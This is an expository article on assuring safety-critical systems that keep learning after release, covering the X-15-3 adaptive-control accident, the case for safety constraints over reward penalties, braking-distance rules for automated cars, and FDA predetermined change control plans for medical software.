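# Verifying and releasing safety-critical systems that keep learning in use

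## What changes when a safety-critical system keeps learning

A safety-critical system is a machine or piece of software whose failure could kill people, destroy valuable property or damage the environment. Aircraft, cars and medical devices are the usual examples. Manufacturers test and analyse such a system before release, and in many industries a regulator must approve it on that evidence. The approval is based on the assumption that the system in service is the same as the one the engineers tested.

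Machine learning strains that assumption. A machine-learned component gets its behaviour from data and can keep changing after release as new data arrive. A flight controller can retune itself during a flight. A maker of driverless cars can retrain its software on last month's driving and send the result to every car it has sold. After each change, some of the old evidence describes a system no longer in use. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that civil aviation engineers carry out safety analyses whenever someone changes the system. That is workable for a few changes a year, but much less so when changes come every week or many times a second.

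### Basic terms

A model is a function that training has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a camera image, and returns an output, such as the label "pedestrian" or a steering angle. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A simple controller may have three, and a large neural network may have billions. An update is any change to a released model's parameters, whether the device or its developer makes it.

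The state of a physical system is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment. For an aircraft, these include altitude, speed, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and the rates of pitch, roll and yaw. When a controller adapts during flight, the aircraft's state is easy to confuse with the controller's parameters, because both change from second to second.

Verification means checking whether a system meets its stated requirements. In the standard form Goodloe gives, a system S is correct if, whenever the starting conditions ψ are true and S runs, S ends in a state where the requirement φ is true. Validation means checking whether φ was the right requirement. If the requirement is to stop a car within 40 metres on dry asphalt, a braking system that always does so passes verification but may still fail validation in a city with icy winters.

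The word "validation" causes trouble because it has two meanings. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) points out that machine-learning engineers use it for checks that the development team runs during training. Software engineers use it for an independent assessment of whether the system serves its users' needs, which is the meaning that matters for an approval.

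### Learned and learning AI

A learning system is any system whose model changes after release, based on data gathered in use. Many developers change the model by retraining it often: they collect data from the systems in use, train a new version on their own computers and release it. Some models instead change on the device during operation, and no engineer examines each new version before the system uses it. A frozen model, by contrast, is trained before release, and its parameters stay fixed until a new version is approved.

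The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, draws the line slightly differently. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which is static in the operating environment, from "learning" AI, which continues to change there. The distinction depends on whether the algorithm stays under the designer's direct control. A frozen model is therefore learned AI, and so is a model that its developer retrains and re-releases, provided each new version goes through its own safety assurance. The FAA considers that condition impossible to meet for learning AI, because no one can qualify every version of a continually changing model. Assurance has to cover the learning process itself, and the agency treats how to do that as a research topic.

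### Two loops

Any automatic controller runs in a loop. It senses its surroundings, interprets the readings, chooses an action and carries it out, and the action changes what it senses next. Ashmore and colleagues describe this loop and a second one around it, in which the data that the system gathers in operation can be used to train a new model. The developer then installs the new model during maintenance, or the system adopts it while running.

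A few symbols make the connection plain. Let x be the state, u the action, w disturbances such as wind, θ the parameters and D the data collected so far. Then at each step t:

- u(t) = π(x(t); θ(t)), where π is the model that chooses the action;
- x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), where f is the physics;
- θ(t+1) = L(θ(t), D(t)), where L is the learning rule.

With a frozen model, the last line drops out, θ is constant, and engineers only have to track how x changes. In a learning system, x and θ change together. The parameters determine the action, the action determines the next state, and the history of states becomes the data that determine the next parameters. A proof about one value of θ does not automatically hold for the next, and working out every state the system can reach becomes much harder.

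How much this matters depends on how fast the parameters change relative to the system's state. If they change once a month, engineers can treat them as constant between releases and examine each version. If they change as fast as the state does, engineers can no longer treat them as constant. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) describes this problem in aviation. Flight control engineers have long relied on gain and phase margins, which measure how much extra amplification or delay a control loop can take before it becomes unstable. These margins apply to linear systems, and an adaptive controller behaves like a linear system only after its parameters have settled under constant commands. The standard margins do not apply while the parameters are still changing, and the parameters change most during complex manoeuvres, when the aircraft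 is also more likely to meet large disturbances.

### How an earlier approval lapses

The most obvious change is to the model's parameters. An update that raises a model's average accuracy can still make it worse in a situation where an error could kill someone. Neural networks are prone to a severe form of this problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data makes a network lose abilities it acquired from earlier data. Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the current examples, but the older tasks depend on the same parameters. If the new data doesn't include the older examples, the training error doesn't reflect the damage. A vehicle's model retrained on a winter of snowy roads could become worse at recognising cyclists in summer light, and a test on snowy roads would not reveal it.

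An approval can also stop being valid when the environment changes, even if the system's parameters do not. For example, a city repaints its road markings, a hospital buys a different scanner, or a device approved for adults comes into use with children. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is approved to work. The FAA expects the developer of a learned system to consider the full range of conditions the product will meet over its life, and warns that departing from that range may impair its performance. Verification may still hold in the narrow sense that the model meets the requirement as written, but the requirement no longer fits the conditions of use.

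The remaining way comes from the outer loop, where the system's own behaviour affects the data it learns from. Suppose a hospital model predicts which patients will deteriorate, and doctors treat the patients it flags. Many recover because of the treatment, so the records show flagged patients doing well. A model retrained on those records without accounting for the treatment will assign such patients a lower risk. Similarly, a vehicle that avoids a difficult junction gathers no data about it, so the retrained version can be weakest where the old one was already weak. Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this. A test set drawn from the same records has the same gap, so the new version may pass despite the flaw.

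### The X-15-3 accident

Engineers working on adaptive control met these problems long before modern machine learning. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. On its highest flights it rose above almost all of the atmosphere and re-entered at several times the speed of sound. Of the three aircraft, only the X-15-3 had the MH-96, an adaptive flight controller made by Minneapolis-Honeywell. The X-15-3 broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that, as of its publication, this was the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

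The MH-96 existed because an aircraft's control surfaces have great effect in dense air and almost none in thin air. The controller compared the rotation rate that the pilot asked for with the rate its sensors measured, multiplied the difference by a number called the gain, and moved the surfaces accordingly. It adjusted a separate gain for pitch, roll and yaw. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the rule: the system raised each gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then held the oscillation below a preset size. In a 2008 reconstruction, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal behind each adjustment as

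y = |G(δ)| − k

where δ is the controller's output, G is a filter that passes only frequencies near the one where instability shows itself, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. A positive y lowered the gain and a negative y raised it. The adjustment therefore depended on a small tremor in the controller's own output.

This usually worked. The MH-96 flew 65 times, and pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system on the other two aircraft for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry. But NASA also recorded faults in the adjustment rule. Electrical noise and abrupt pilot commands could lower a gain at the wrong time. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and mask the tremor, causing the gain to rise past its safe value. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and when pitch commands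 used all of the surfaces' available movement, none was left to stop a roll.

Barshi, Statler and Orr time the events of the last flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. According to NASA (2015), the motor was a commercial part that had caused no trouble at lower altitudes, and nobody had tested it for the thin air higher up. Warning lights came on. Adams rocked the wings further than intended during a planned manoeuvre, and the nose began to drift to the right.

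At its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, the aircraft was 15 degrees off its heading, according to *Michael J. Adams*, NASA's biography of the pilot. The drift then resumed, and at 230,000 feet the aircraft entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The control room had no display of heading, and about half a minute before Adams reported the spin, the flight controller had told him he was in "real good shape".

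The aircraft came out of the spin upside down in a 45-degree dive, high enough to have a good chance of recovering. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. It drove the control surfaces back and forth between the ends of their travel at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, and it kept the pitch gain from decreasing as the air got denser. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

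The adaptive gains led to the aircraft's destruction, but they did not start the accident. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to structural loads from the oscillation that the MH-96 induced, and trace the start of the accident to the untested motor. They also list causes unrelated to adaptation: a key instrument that showed different quantities in different modes, a heavy workload for the pilot, and a ground crew that let the flight continue after clear signs of malfunction. They judge that the flight could very likely have been recovered if the ground crew had aborted it, and that the limit cycle would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. The original accident board gave more weight to the pilot, citing distraction, misreading of his instruments and possible vertigo. The later analysis found no evidence that disorientation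 affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. The gains cannot be fully separated from the other causes, since electrical noise was known to push the gains down and lasted until just before the spin.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, focused on the controller, the MH-96. They concluded that its interaction with the aircraft's changing dynamics might have caused the instability, and they proposed a replacement based on Lyapunov stability theory. With this theory, a designer proves that errors stay bounded by showing that an energy-like quantity cannot grow. The replacement also accounts for the limited travel of the control surfaces.

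The 2008 paper by the same researchers describes an earlier simulation. They had no flight recordings, so they represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated MH-96 then produced a heading drift and dive similar to those in the accident, along with a limit cycle, while their own adaptive controller completed the manoeuvre under the same failure. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. It therefore identifies a failure that would have been enough to defeat the MH-96, but does not establish whether that failure occurred. Dydek and colleagues' claim that a modern controller would have brought all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights home safely goes well beyond this evidence. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), which drew on reconstructed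 flight data, describes electrical, control and instrument failures acting together. A better gain rule would have removed only one of these.

No one had proved that the MH-96 controller's gains would stay within safe limits once the control surfaces reached their own limits, and 64 earlier flights could not prove it.

### Reasons for and against freezing a model

When a model is frozen at release, its test results still apply to the model in service, investigators can rerun it after an accident and get the same behaviour, and corrupted data from the field cannot alter it. Catastrophic forgetting cannot happen either, because training has stopped. These are strong reasons to freeze a system that works in stable, well-understood conditions, and anyone who wants the model to change should have to justify it.

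The arguments for freezing a model weaken as conditions become less predictable. A frozen model keeps its known faults until someone replaces it, and it becomes less safe whenever conditions move away from its training data. The X-15 flights also provided evidence for adapting. Flight conditions changed fastest during re-entry, and the aircraft with fixed-gain controllers usually kept oscillating into the phase when air pressure rose quickly. A pilot who tried to stop the motion by hand could easily make it worse. The adaptive controller, the MH-96, damped most of the oscillation before that phase. Its designers also did not need to know the aerodynamics accurately in advance, and it coped when engineers coated one side of the tail with half an inch of heat-shielding material.

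NASA returned to adaptation for the Space Launch System, its heavy rocket, on similar grounds. It reasoned that if there were no uncertainty about the vehicle or its surroundings, engineers could tune a fixed controller before flight and leave it alone. It also cited launch records from 1990 to 2002, in which better guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of the failures that began with some other malfunction. That figure covers more than adaptive control, and NASA claimed only a possible benefit. The design is more persuasive than the figure. A conventional fixed-gain controller does the main job, and a simple adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet, flying more than 100 rocket-like trajectories.

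Frequent retraining by the developer looks like a compromise, since it keeps the model current and still leaves a fixed version to test each time. The FAA notes that data from service expose faults quickly and show how urgently they need correcting, but that a developer can release updates only as fast as it can assure them. If assembling the evidence takes three months, a developer that wants to release every month has to reuse evidence from earlier versions, and it can do so safely only if it knows which properties the update left unchanged.

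## Writing constraints that every version must satisfy

A developer can check whether an update preserved a safety property only if someone has written the property down as a constraint, an explicit condition that every version must satisfy, however well it performs otherwise. Training alone does not supply constraints, because it optimizes the average score. If wheelchair users appear in one street image in 2,000, a pedestrian detector can miss all of them and still be right on 99.95% of images.

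### Why a penalty for harm is not enough

Many controllers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Designers usually deal with harm by subtracting points for it. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each minute it saves and loses 1,000 for a collision. An overtaking manoeuvre that saves a minute and causes a collision once in 10,000 attempts gains 1 point and loses 0.1 on average, so training favours it. A fleet that makes the manoeuvre a million times a year will have about 100 collisions a year as a result. A constraint of at most one collision per million attempts would rule the manoeuvre out, however much time it saved.

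Some published reward functions let a car make up for a collision by reaching its goal. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a simulated car 1 point for reaching its goal, deducts 0.75 for each collision and lets the car drive on. A car that hits one other vehicle and then reaches its goal still finishes with 0.25, more than a parked car gets. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the reward includes +25 points for arriving and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those points alone, a car that hit someone on 60% of its trips and arrived on the other 40% would average +1 per trip.

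Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for this fault systematically by comparing a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one on which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine published rewards they could evaluate gave the crash the higher score. They also calculated that, even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old before its expected score fell below that of a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road standards do not apply. Fixed penalties remain in use, as in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds and gives −5 to any stretch that contains a collision.

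A larger penalty helps, but it can also teach a beginner to stay parked, because its early driving is too poor to be worth the risk. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. That still leaves a mismatch, because a penalty sets an exchange rate between harm and performance, while a safety requirement sets a level of harm. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compare the two problems directly:

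- with a penalty: minimise f(θ) + c·g(θ);
- with a constraint: minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ ε.

Here f is the loss in performance, g the amount of harm, c the penalty weight and ε the highest harm allowed. In their example, the designer picks a number x between 0 and π/2, the loss is cos x and the harm is sin x. If ε is 0.6, the best permitted choice has a harm of 0.6 and a loss of 0.8. No penalty weight produces this choice. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the harm is 1, and if c is above 1, it is at x = 0, where the harm is 0 but the loss rises to 1. A correct weight does exist for convex problems, roughly those whose graph is a single bowl, but neural network training is rarely convex.

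Finding a usable weight also takes trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues report a case in which finding a weight that set half of a network's parameters to zero took seven complete training runs. A learning system may have to repeat this search at every update, because the same weight can produce a different level of harm on new data. For an auditor, the most important argument is about accountability, because raising ε is a visible decision to allow more harm, while lowering c has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

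Some training methods target the constraint directly, for instance by automatically raising c while g exceeds ε and lowering it afterwards. These methods help with the search, but as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data, so someone still has to check the constraint outside training.

### Four kinds of constraint

A **limit on states** keeps the physical system out of dangerous situations:

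h(x(t)) ≥ 0 at every time t

where x is the state and h is a function that turns negative when the state is unsafe. For a car approaching an obstacle, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop.

A **rule linking inputs to outputs** restricts the model's response to certain inputs:

if z is in A, then π(z; θ) is in B

where z is the input, A a set of inputs and B the set of permitted actions. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, give an example for robotaxis: when a fire engine with its lights or siren on is nearby, leave the travel lanes, even if the car's own software estimates a low risk of collision. San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, and a car can obstruct a fire engine without touching anything.

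A **bound on an error rate** suits components that will sometimes be wrong. A detector might have to miss no more than one in 10,000 pedestrians within 40 metres. Since nobody can observe a probability directly, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, state such a requirement with a confidence level:

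P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the tolerated error rate and δ the accepted chance that the evidence is misleading. Developers can test each update against a bound in this form. The bound needs to name its conditions, such as night, rain or children, or it turns back into an average that hides the worst case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, makes a related distinction between limits on an expected quantity, on a probability and on every individual state. A limit on expected harm permits a disastrous trip if enough quiet trips offset it.

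A **limit on how far or how fast the model may change** compares versions:

‖θ_new − θ_approved‖ ≤ r and ‖θ(t+1) − θ(t)‖ ≤ s

where the bars measure the distance between two sets of parameters. A car that estimates its own braking strength might be free to move the estimate by 0.1 m/s² a week, and never by more than 0.5 from the approved value. It needs both limits, because twenty weekly steps of 0.1 add up to 2.

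Distance between parameters is a crude measure of danger, though, because a tiny change in a large network can reverse a decision while a large change may have no effect. Keeping an update within the radius r is evidence of safety only if someone has proved that every parameter value inside it meets the other constraints, which makes it a certified parameter region. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, prefer to compare versions at the component's boundary. If the new version provably gives the surrounding components the same guarantees under the same assumptions, engineers may not need to verify the whole system again.

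### The braking example

A car with braking strength b loses b metres per second of speed every second. From speed v, it takes v/b seconds to stop and averages v/2 over that time, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. At 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s², it covers 10 m. The constraint is d ≥ v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the obstacle when braking starts.

Now suppose the model estimates b from its own stops. After several dry weeks its estimate is b = 6, so the car waits to brake until the obstacle is 8.3 m away. When rain lowers b to 4, the car needs 12.5 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at √(v² − 2bd) = √(100 − 2 × 4 × 8.33), or about 5.8 m/s (21 km/h). A check that used the learned value of b would have found nothing wrong up to the moment of braking.

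The update made the collision worse, but even with the original b = 5, the car would have braked at 10 m and hit the obstacle at 4.5 m/s. The constraint is at fault because it treats b as a known number when b depends on the road. A sounder version, d ≥ v²/(2b_min), replaces the learned estimate with the weakest braking that can occur in the operating domain. If b_min is 4, the car has to brake at 12.5 m whatever the model has learned.

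Real traffic adds a reaction time and a moving vehicle ahead. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye have used in test vehicles, requires a following distance of

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and may accelerate at a during its reaction time ρ, then brakes with strength b_r or more. The front car travels at v_f and brakes with strength b_f at most.

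In the Intel-funded study *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast set out the assumptions behind this formula. Tyre grip, slope, bends, worn brakes and a splash from a puddle can all push b_r below its assumed minimum. They calculated the distance for two cars at 25 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and a front car that can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²). The rear car needs 40.5 m if it can brake at 0.6 g, but 695 m if ice reduces its braking to 0.05 g.

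A single worst-case value would keep cars hundreds of metres apart on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own bounds, and switching between them as the weather and road change. Engineers can then prove the distance safe within each set, but they still can't be certain that the car has selected the right set.

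### How constraints go wrong

The same study found that the RSS formula misses a hazard because it compares only the positions where the two cars stop. A rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The formula gives a positive gap despite the crash, so Koopman and colleagues added a condition that covers the whole manoeuvre.

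Other hazards are missing from the constraints because nobody thought of them. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. Pulling over is usually the cautious choice. A rule against moving before locating a person the car has just hit would have covered this case, but no such rule stopped the car. Another robotaxi tracked the front half of an articulated bus ahead of it and drove into the rear half. If there are very many such hazards, each extremely rare, no list will be complete at release. Zheng and colleagues suggest that large language models could draft constraints from regulations and accident reports, with independent checks because a well-formed rule can still omit an important exception.

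When a known hazard is hard to measure, designers may use a proxy. Time to collision, the seconds left before two vehicles meet if neither changes course or speed, is a useful warning sign for human drivers. *To Err Is Human* (2021) questions whether it means the same for automated ones. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) compared safety metrics on recordings of ordinary highway driving and of crashes and near misses, and found no dominant consensus among them. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, which is how far a test car drives between times when the automation gives up control or a human takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious safety driver who takes over early makes this figure worse while preventing collisions. Proxies also become less reliable when a learning system optimises them, and each update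 gives the system another chance to exploit the difference between the proxy and the hazard.

Constraints on perception are also hard to write because no formula defines categories such as "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. An engineer can write "if pedestrian(z), then brake", but needs a learned detector to decide what counts as a pedestrian. It is also unclear whether the category includes a rider pushing a bicycle or a worker half inside a manhole. Bensalem and colleagues note that in one formal language for such rules, pedestrian(x) means that x really is a pedestrian, while the car has only its network's classification. Zheng and colleagues observe that if the detector misses a person, all the later reasoning can be formally correct but rest on a wrong world model.

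### Requirements known only through samples

When nobody can write the rule, developers still have examples of right and wrong decisions. Bensalem and colleagues propose using these to build a monitor that runs beside the network. The developer records the features that the network computed for each past decision, groups similar records and draws a box around each group. Each box is defined by a range of values for every feature. Boxes around correct decisions are positive, and boxes around mistakes are negative. In use, the monitor accepts a decision whose features fall in a positive box and rejects one whose features fall in a negative box.

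The proposed guarantee has two parts: a bound on the error rate inside each box, and a bound on how often the monitor misjudges whether an input belongs in a confirmed box. The researchers left combining them into a single figure for future work. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools they suggest, shows roughly how much data is needed. At 95% confidence, the true error rate in a box exceeds the observed rate by at most √(ln 20/(2n)), where n is the number of past cases. This margin is 3.9% for 1,000 cases without an error, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 1.5 million cases. Sharper bounds exist for error-free records, but they also assume that the cases are independent and come from the same conditions as future use.

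The boxes have to cover most of what the system encounters, because a monitor that rejected everything would be safe but useless. Learning makes this harder because an update changes the features that the network computes. Boxes drawn for the old version may no longer fit, so the developer has to rebuild and recheck them.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns from recordings of a task done safely, where the constraints the demonstrators obeyed are unknown. The algorithm rates each action on both expected reward and estimated safety. This may well produce careful behaviour, but it allows some potentially unsafe steps for the sake of reward and gives an auditor no stated limit to check.

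### Several constraints or one net risk

The number of constraints a system must meet depends partly on how "safe" is defined. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, want to replace this definition. They define a safety constraint as any limit that stakeholders place on risk or on another aspect of the system, and they consider a system acceptable when a safety case shows that it meets all of these constraints. One constraint is that the system must cause no more harm overall than human drivers do. Others forbid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups or driving in ways that would count as negligent in a human.

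They support this with cases in which the total improves but the result is still hard to accept, such as road deaths halving while pedestrian deaths double. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, gives a starker example in which US road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman rejects any weighting meant to correct the total, such as counting a child's death more heavily, because a single sum always allows safety gains for one group to outweigh losses for another. This is the same objection raised earlier to penalties in training, applied here to road users.

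The opposing argument is that people die while the release of a better-than-human system is delayed. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite its best-known form, a 2017 report in which Kalra and Groves argued for deploying automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. By that reasoning, refusing to deploy in Koopman's example leads to 30,000 avoidable deaths a year. Also in 2017, a German government commission took a weaker position, that automated cars should be licensed only if they cause less harm than human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo treat measuring the effect on injuries as one key part of the evidence. An open-ended list of constraints is also a problem because, if road users are divided into enough groups, one group will show a higher risk by chance. Koopman would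 forbid only a "substantive" increase, but someone still has to decide what counts as substantive.

Koopman and Widen also want net risk to fall, so the dispute is over whether that is enough. Even someone who cares only about total deaths has a practical reason to want other constraints on a learning system, because they cannot use the death rate to decide on next week's update. When Koopman and Widen wrote, there was about one death per 74 million miles on US roads, and robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. Koopman and Widen estimated that a meaningful death rate might take a hundred times more driving, and the earlier miles may no longer count after each software update.

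### A test for every constraint

A constraint is useful after release only if the system or its developer can then measure a quantity that would reveal a violation. Some of the examples above meet this condition better than others.

| Constraint | Quantity to measure in use | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at v²/(2b_min) or earlier | Speed, distance and deceleration at each stop | Poor grip that no recent stop has revealed |
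| Leave the lane for a fire engine | The car's response in every recorded encounter | Encounters that the sensors did not register |
| Miss at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 | Misses that a second sensor or human reviewers find in a random sample | People whom both overlooked |
| Keep the braking estimate within 0.5 m/s² of the approved value | The estimate itself | Harm from a change within the limit |

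The pedestrian constraint is the hardest to measure, because a missed pedestrian leaves no entry in the detector's own log. The limit on the braking estimate is the easiest to measure but, on its own, shows the least about harm. Zheng and colleagues warn that engineers can prove some properties at the design stage that they cannot monitor later, because these properties depend on hidden physical quantities or future behaviour, or take too long to compute.

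Sometimes the system can act to obtain the measurement. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could brake occasionally to check that its brakes still work as assumed. Otherwise the developer needs to rewrite the constraint. For example, "The road always allows 4 m/s²", which the car cannot confirm before it brakes, could become "Near freezing, assume ice and slow down until a brake test shows better grip". The new version depends on a thermometer reading and a measured deceleration, both of which the developer can check in the log.

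## Agreeing in advance which changes are allowed

Traditionally, the regulator reviews every significant change before it reaches users. With a change plan, the developer describes its future updates and the tests each one must pass, and the regulator approves the plan together with the first version. The developer then doesn't have to apply again to release an update that passes. Innolitics, a consultancy that takes medical software through approval, compares this to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code, except that "you're getting your tests pre-approved" (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

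Medical devices in the United States have the most detailed version. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates them, proposed the "predetermined change control plan" in 2019. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's detailed advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and its August 2025 reissue keeps the same three-part structure. The advice is not binding, but the law is, and it lets a manufacturer make a change that follows an authorised plan without a new submission.

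### What goes into an FDA plan

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each intended change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA gives three kinds of change that may qualify: retraining the model on more data of the same type, accepting the same input from new equipment such as another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The agency recommends a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test individually.

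The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. For a typical retraining, it works like this:

1. A trigger named in the plan occurs, such as a set quantity of new data or a measured shift in the data.
2. The manufacturer collects and labels new cases by the agreed method. It keeps the test cases out of training, and generally takes them from different hospitals.
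3. It retrains the parts of the model that the plan allows it to change.
4. It compares the result with both the original device and the latest version, using pass marks fixed in advance.
5. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it. If it passes, the manufacturer installs it, revises the labelling, tells users what has changed and keeps monitoring.

Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that under the final guidance only an "unresolvable" failure blocks an update. If the manufacturer traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, it may run the test again. Retesting is reasonable if a hospital sent corrupted files, but allowing it gives a manufacturer a motive to look for an innocent explanation whenever a test goes badly.

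The last part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change compared with the unmodified device, how the changes affect one another, and the combined effect of making them all. Keeping the list of changes short makes this assessment more practical, because a manufacturer that can make any combination of five changes could produce 32 different versions of the device.

The FDA does not see the test results before an update goes out, so it relies heavily on the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its internal procedures for designing, testing and documenting a product. For the highest-risk devices, the FDA must refuse a plan if it finds that the manufacturer's methods or facilities break the FDA's quality rules. For most other devices, it can refuse a plan over such violations only when they are likely to pose a serious risk to health. If a manufacturer departs from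 its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

### One plan worked through

The FDA illustrates its advice with six invented devices. One is software for intensive care that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan has two acceptance criteria:

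- false alarms must fall by a statistically significant amount;
- sensitivity, the share of real episodes that trigger an alarm, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's sensitivity.

The FDA leaves the figures as letters, so suppose that the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points. The retrained model has to show a sensitivity above 87%. The manufacturer tests it on 1,000 recorded episodes and it detects 890, or 89%. Chance could have flattered that result, so what counts is the lower end of the range that the data support. At 95% confidence this is about

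0.89 − 1.645 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 1000) = 0.874

or 87.4%, so the update passes, provided that false alarms have also fallen. With 400 episodes and the same 89%, the lower end is 86.4% and the update fails. The model is no worse, but the manufacturer has too little evidence to release it.

The margin is measured against the original device because a series of small permitted losses could otherwise add up. But the criterion uses an average, which can hide a large loss in a small group. Suppose children account for 5% of the episodes, and the update cuts the model's sensitivity from 90% to 70% for them but leaves it at 90% for adults. Overall sensitivity falls by only one point, to 89%, and the update passes. The FDA tells manufacturers to consider patient groups throughout the plan and to explain how they will notice changes within them. A plan protects children in this example only if it sets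 a separate pass mark for them and requires enough test cases to apply it.

### Changes that still need a new submission

A change has to appear in the plan, and the manufacturer has to make it as the plan prescribes. The FDA's examples show that the agency applies both conditions strictly.

| Device | Update within the plan | Update that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | A claim that the software predicts instability before it begins |
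| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | Images from a thermal camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at certain sites | The same retraining, but scored against a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more makes of X-ray machine | Detection of a collapsed lung on the same images |

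The reference standard matters in the ventilator case even though the manufacturer made exactly the change it had listed. The standard is the set of answers that the manufacturer treats as correct when it scores the model, so if it changes, the old pass mark no longer means what it did when the FDA accepted it.

Improvements can also fall outside a plan, as happened with the monitor and the X-ray software. The retrained monitor recognised trouble early, which nobody had planned, and the plan contained no method for testing predictions about the future. The lung detector was as accurate as the feeding-tube detector, but a new function creates new ways to cause harm, such as a doctor relying on the software when it misses a finding.

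Changes to the plan itself generally need a submission too. All planned changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA thinks most changes to the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, would be too hard to judge in advance.

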